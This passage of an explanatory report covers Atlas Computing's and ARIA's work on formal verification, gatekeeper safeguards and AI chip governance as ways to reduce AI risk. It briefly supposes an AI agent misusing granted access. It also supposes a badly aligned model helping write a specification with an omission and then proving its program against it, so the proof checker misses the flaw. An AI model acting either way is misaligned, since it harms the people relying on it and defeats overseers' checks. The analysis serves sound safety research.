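The best reply for infrastructure is that most of these objections don't apply to ordinary software. Proving that a server never leaks memory requires an accurate model of a processor, which engineers can write and test, but not a model of human biology. Hatfield-Dodds himself is "broadly a fan" of using AI to build verified software, as long as nobody treats it as a substitute for work on AI safety.

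His criticism is stronger for claims about the physical world than for claims about software. Engineers can prove that a controller never sends a pump a command to exceed its maximum speed. But to prove that a town's water stays safe to drink, they would also need to model the pipes, chemistry, sensors and staff.

### Who would pay for it

An operator also needs a reason to buy verified software. Let *C* be its extra cost, *p*₀ the probability of a serious breach without it, *p*₁ the probability with it, and *L* the operator's loss from a breach. Leaving aside discounting and any other benefits, verification pays when

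*C* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*.

In an example with invented numbers, verified software costs a water company an extra $2 million over ten years and cuts its chance of a serious breach in that time from 10% to 6%. The remaining risk comes mostly from stolen passwords, bad settings and unverified equipment. A breach would cause $100 million of damage in total. If the company bears all of it, verification saves an expected 0.04 × $100 million = $4 million, and is worth buying.

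If the company bears only $20 million of the loss, and the rest falls on households and businesses that lose their water, the company's expected saving drops to $800,000. It then won't pay $2 million, even though the public would gain another $3.2 million.

| Invented case | Fall in breach probability | Company's loss from a breach | Company's expected saving | Worth $2 million to the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
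| Company bears the whole loss | 4 points | $100 million | $4 million | Yes |
| Same, but half of the benefit disappears as attackers switch to stolen passwords | 2 points | $100 million | $2 million | Breaks even |
| Public bears 80% of the loss | 4 points | $20 million | $0.8 million | No |
| Same, but AI doubles both breach probabilities | 8 points | $20 million | $1.6 million | No |

In the last case the threat has doubled, and the company still has no financial reason to act. A government could change that by making the company liable for more of the damage, by requiring verified software, or by paying part of the cost. In the third case, a subsidy of just over $1.2 million would be enough, and the public would still be about $2 million better off.

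Sharing the proof would also help. Suppose $1.5 million of the $2 million pays for a proof that any water company can reuse, and the other $500,000 pays for installation. If 50 companies split the cost of the proof, each pays $30,000 plus installation, or $530,000. That is less than the $800,000 each expects to save, so each company would come out ahead even though the public bears most of the loss. But no company would pay for the whole proof by itself, and each would rather wait for another to do it. This makes widely shared components such as WireGuard good candidates for government or charitable funding.

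## How this is meant to reduce AI risk, and how Atlas's emphasis has changed

The last of Atlas's four premises is that wide use of verified software would make AI less dangerous. Atlas has described three ways this could happen. Verified systems would be harder for an AI, or people using one, to break into. People could refuse to act on an AI's output unless it came with proof that it was safe. And if verified AI tools were cheap and useful, researchers might work on those instead of riskier general models. Events since 2024 have supported the argument about break-ins and gone against the one about researchers.

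### Fewer systems to break into

An AI that tried to do harm through computers would need either permission to use them or a flaw that let it in. Verification removes some of these flaws whatever the AI's goals are, so this protection doesn't depend on solving alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. It also helps against criminals and governments that use AI for hacking. Miyazono (2025), in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, argued that verification becomes more important as AI-generated code spreads.

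The strongest evidence is the work on 123 open-source libraries described in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). During that work, Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Jason Gross, formerly of Atlas, co-wrote the paper.

The proofs guarantee less than the number of libraries suggests. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that they cover 239 entry points, the places where Google's OSS-Fuzz project feeds test data into the libraries. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, but not that a library gives the right answer. They also assume a model of Linux running on RISC-V, a processor design that few servers use.

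The main objection to this route is that many AI risks don't involve a software flaw. A company might give an AI agent access to its payment system, and the agent could misuse that access without breaking in. An AI could also help somebody make a biological weapon. Suppose 30% of the total risk from AI involved software flaws, and verification removed half of that. Total risk would fall by 15%, or by less if attackers switched to other methods.

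*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* presents verification as one of several defences, alongside safeguards against misuse of the most advanced models. According to the paper, better AI should remove many of the practical barriers to verification, but not all.

### Requiring proof of what an AI produces

In its April 2024 announcement, Atlas Computing mainly emphasized "external safeguards that limit AI outputs". This approach extended the workflow for verified code to AI outputs in general. A person, group or institution would set basic safety requirements, and a checker would reject any output without evidence that it met them. PL Network's directory entry, *Atlas Computing Initiative*, summarizes the aim: "Humanity needs tools to set rules that AI must prove it's obeying."

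Atlas compared this with Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model judges outputs against principles that people write. Those principles are so nuanced that only a language model can apply them. Atlas wanted a formal specification to set an objective minimum that software without machine learning could enforce.

The idea belongs to a family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI. *Towards guaranteed safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple and colleagues, describes three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how actions affect the world; a safety specification; and a verifier that checks the AI's output against both. Dalrymple, widely known as davidad, set up ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme to develop this approach. He and Miyazono had worked closely at Protocol Labs, but Atlas received no money from ARIA.

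The two organisations planned to divide the work. ARIA would study the foundations, using physical systems such as the British electricity grid. Atlas would build simpler tools from narrow AI and find users for them. Atlas reasoned that government departments would more readily adopt whatever ARIA's programme eventually produced if they were already using such tools.

For software, this is the workflow that engineers have now used on cryptographic code. Physical actions are much harder, because somebody has to define harm and predict when it will occur. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, gives one possible form for a specification: a limit on how much an action may raise the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. If π is the AI's plan, *M* is the world model and ε is the extra risk people will accept, the condition is

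P<sub>*M*</sub>(harm | π) − P<sub>*M*</sub>(harm | do nothing) ≤ ε.

Suppose an AI proposes a plan for running an electricity grid. According to a model of the grid, the chance of a blackout tomorrow is 0.10% if the operators change nothing and 0.11% under the AI's plan. If they will accept an increase of 0.02 percentage points, the plan passes. But suppose the model omits a substation that is about to flood, and the plan sends more power through it. The real chance of a blackout might be 5%, and the proof that the plan meets the limit would still be valid, because it is only about the model. The operators also have to decide what counts as a blackout, and whether cutting off a hospital is worse than cutting off a thousand homes.

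Atlas recognised this difficulty and chose biochemistry as a test. It wanted to organise a competition in forecasting toxicity, modelled on CASP, in which researchers predict the shapes of proteins before the answers are public. A list of measurable effects on the body might then serve as a specification language. If *b<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) is the size of effect *i* for a molecule *x*, and *t<sub>i</sub>* is the highest safe level, the molecule passes when

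*b<sub>i</sub>*(*x*) ≤ *t<sub>i</sub>* for every *i* on the list.

A molecule that poisons people in a way not on the list would pass. Nobody can calculate most of the listed effects exactly for a new molecule, so a machine-learning model would have to estimate them, and the checker would be applying its limits to those estimates. This is close to Hatfield-Dodds's objection about DNA synthesis machines.

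The competition might have shown how serious these problems are, but it doesn't seem to have taken place. In February 2024 Miyazono described the project as "pretty much on the back burner" for a month or two. It was still part of the plan in April, but he doesn't mention it in his regular updates from July 2024 to February 2026.

External safeguards also protect people only from the AI systems that have to pass through them. ARIA's original thesis, from early 2024, was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs. Ammann now writes that timely international agreement on this has become less likely. A developer can still use a gatekeeper voluntarily, but that doesn't protect people from a competitor's AI deployed without one.

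### Drawing research away from general models

According to Miyazono's February 2024 update, Atlas hoped it could direct AI research towards "asymmetrically defensive capabilities rather than risky ones" if products with quantitative safety guarantees proved easy and rewarding to build. Developers could start with separate, well-defined domains and later fill in the gaps between them, instead of trying to solve alignment all at once.

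In the two-page paper, Atlas Computing argued for new architectures that generate verified outputs, rather than more capable transformer-based language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude.

This could work only if the specialised systems could compete with general models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude, which have so far done much of the best verification work. A company that wants verified code therefore has little reason to invest in a different kind of AI, because it can buy access to a general model and attach a proof checker.

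ARIA reached much the same conclusion about its own spending. It had planned to fund a team to develop specialised machine learning for the Safeguarded AI workflow, but stopped the selection process shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple says he would probably have chosen none of the applicants, because he now expected many of the necessary capabilities "to come online soon by default". The last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations.

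Work on verification may even speed up general AI. Dalrymple expects the leading AI companies to train future models on ARIA's open-source tools, because a proof checker gives feedback that is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. He calls this a "win-win", since the tools become more valuable as models get better at using them. That may be true for software security, but money spent on verification would help make general models more capable, which is the opposite of what Atlas hoped for in 2024.

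A weaker version of Atlas's argument still holds. If proofs were easy to produce, they could change how people use general models. For example, a bank might accept AI-written code only when it came with a proof. This would make the models' output safer without slowing their development. Atlas hasn't offered evidence that any AI developer has moved resources away from general capabilities because verified tools were available.

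### Differential development and d/acc

Atlas called the technologies it wanted to promote "asymmetrically risk-reducing", meaning that they should lower risk more than they raise it. The idea resembles two better-known ones. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, arguing that people should try to develop protective technologies before dangerous ones. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, introduced d/acc in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. The "d" stands for defensive and decentralised, among other things, and "acc" for acceleration.

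| | What to speed up | What to slow down | Role of decentralisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Technologies that protect against large risks | Dangerous technologies, above all those that threaten human survival | Not part of the principle |
| Buterin | Defensive technologies, especially those that work without a central authority | Relies mainly on building defences | Central |
| Atlas, 2024 | AI tools that secure systems or help people review AI outputs | General capabilities, by attracting researchers to something else | Users write their own specifications |

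Verified software fits all three. It is a good example of what Buterin wants because anybody can run a proof checker on their own computer without having to trust the programmer or a government inspector. The three differ on enforcement. If every powerful AI had to pass through a gatekeeper, somebody would have to choose the specification and punish developers who ignored it. Bostrom's principle could justify such a requirement if it reduced the danger enough, but a supporter of d/acc would worry about giving anybody that much power.

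Atlas's work on computer chips raises the same issue. In July 2024 Miyazono compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency's work, saying that inspectors can't watch every atom of uranium-235, but similar monitoring might be possible for the processors that run AI. Such a system would need an inspector, or at least an agreement about what the chips should allow.

Miyazono's position on d/acc is unclear. In October 2024 he listed himself as a speaker at d/acc day, an event in Bangkok the following month, but the listing doesn't indicate his views. He has said more about wanting a broad coalition. The April 2024 announcement suggested that the approach would appeal even to people who want AI to advance faster, because automated and transparent regulation could be less burdensome.

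### From safeguards to neglected problems

Early in 2024, Atlas wanted to win acceptance for provable safety as an approach to AI risk. Its goals for the year included holding a 200-person conference and persuading NIST, the US standards agency, to take the approach seriously. The April announcement named two starting domains, formal methods and biochemistry. Once these were well advanced, Atlas expected to hand them to start-ups or focused research organisations, time-limited nonprofit teams that each build one technical tool or dataset.

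The hardware project was the first to leave Atlas. In mid-2024 Atlas took on Mehmet Sencan for three months to prototype "Hardware Enabled Governors", which would build controls on the use of AI chips into the hardware. Miyazono reported that by early 2025 Atlas was spinning this work out as a company called Earendil, with funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Earendil would develop designs and manufacturing methods for the chips' security layers, and Miyazono would stay on as a senior adviser.

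Gross had also left by April 2025, but Atlas still had wide ambitions for verification. That month Miyazono reported that Atlas had just held a Guaranteed Safe AI Summit for about 40 experts. He saw demand for large, well-funded efforts in hardware governance and AI-assisted verification, and some early interest in formalising rules for AI outside software.

Atlas Computing changed its strategy in August 2025. It announced that it would list important, neglected problems related to powerful AI and make it easier for specialists to start solving them. A solution might be a company, a nonprofit, a policy or a project inside an AI lab. On the same day, the Institute for Progress, a think tank, published Miyazono's proposal for the US defence department to lead a search for "sleeper agents", AI models with hidden harmful behaviour. That search would involve testing models, which is very different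 from proving software correct.

Miyazono had also become a research fellow at Convergent Research, a nonprofit that sets up focused research organisations. He wrote that verification and hardware governance "make more sense" at that scale, and that he would continue much of the work there. Since these projects had taken up much of his time at Atlas, the move freed Atlas to work on something else.

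In November 2025 Miyazono shared a public list of opportunities for new organisations. By February 2026 Atlas was calling its goal an "AI Resilient future", meaning a society able to withstand harm from capable AI. Miyazono was recruiting "field strategists" and raising money to build organisations that would work towards it. Atlas's list of challenges included biosecurity, protecting AI models from theft, and about 20 challenges in cybersecurity. Other funders were moving in the same direction. Later in 2026, the OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* reported that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for AI resilience.

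Atlas's announcements and updates over these two years discuss legacy code, security-critical systems and specification engineering, but never present them as an official list of focus areas. Legacy code was one source from which AI might extract specifications, critical infrastructure was the main reason to want verified software, and specifications were the intended output of Atlas's tools.

### Demoted or handed over

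In 2024 Atlas presented verification as the model for making AI safe in one domain after another, but by 2026 it gave verification much less prominence when describing itself publicly. Miyazono's February update mentions CSLib, the shared Lean library, under "Other updates". On its home page in April, Atlas presented verification as "an example" of a neglected problem, under cybersecurity.

But Atlas had always intended to pass its projects on, and the reason Miyazono gave in August 2025 is plausible. Atlas had only a handful of staff, and building tools that ordinary developers can use to write and check specifications would take a dedicated engineering team several years. Atlas also continued to bring people together. In 2025 it organised FMxAI, a conference on formal methods and AI, and Open Collective's *Atlas Computing* lists another for June 2026, along with a project to advance guaranteed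 safe AI.

Atlas seems to have both stopped treating verification as its main answer to AI risk and tried to find others to continue the work. This only partly succeeded. Gross started Theorem, which has helped produce some of the largest proofs so far, and Earendil took over the hardware. Atlas has had less success with the specification tools, although specifications are now the harder part of the problem. In April 2026 it wrote that Miyazono was still "designing" a focused research organisation to build these tools. His profile at Convergent Research describes his job as finding and addressing bottlenecks in AI "systemic security", and doesn't mention the organisation.

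### ARIA's different choice

ARIA responded to the same rapid progress in AI by putting more money into verification. Under its revised thesis, it is moving the £18 million once meant for specialised machine learning into a toolkit for building and checking mathematical models, specifications and proofs. Ammann, who has succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, also gives resilience as the aim but, unlike Atlas, expects to achieve it mainly through verification.

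The programme will start with cybersecurity and is due to finish at the end of 2027. Dalrymple had suggested a verified firewall as a first demonstration, to protect the internet connections that have replaced dedicated wires in power grids, water systems and air traffic control. This is close to Atlas's original case for securing infrastructure, and Dalrymple and Atlas both cite HACMS as evidence. ARIA has chosen Kathleen Fisher, who led HACMS, as its next chief executive.

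ARIA is also paying for work much like Atlas's Specification IDE. Part of the toolkit is meant to help people write specifications, find hidden assumptions and test awkward cases. Another part deals with how people who disagree about acceptable risks should settle on one specification, a question that Atlas's tools left mostly to the user.

Ammann lists several things that ARIA still doesn't know, including how far it can rely on the AI models doing the work. The programme assumes that the models can help a great deal without being trusted blindly, but she notes that this depends on how aligned and reliable they are. A badly aligned model could help write a specification that leaves something out, then correctly prove that its program meets that specification, and a proof checker wouldn't catch the omission.
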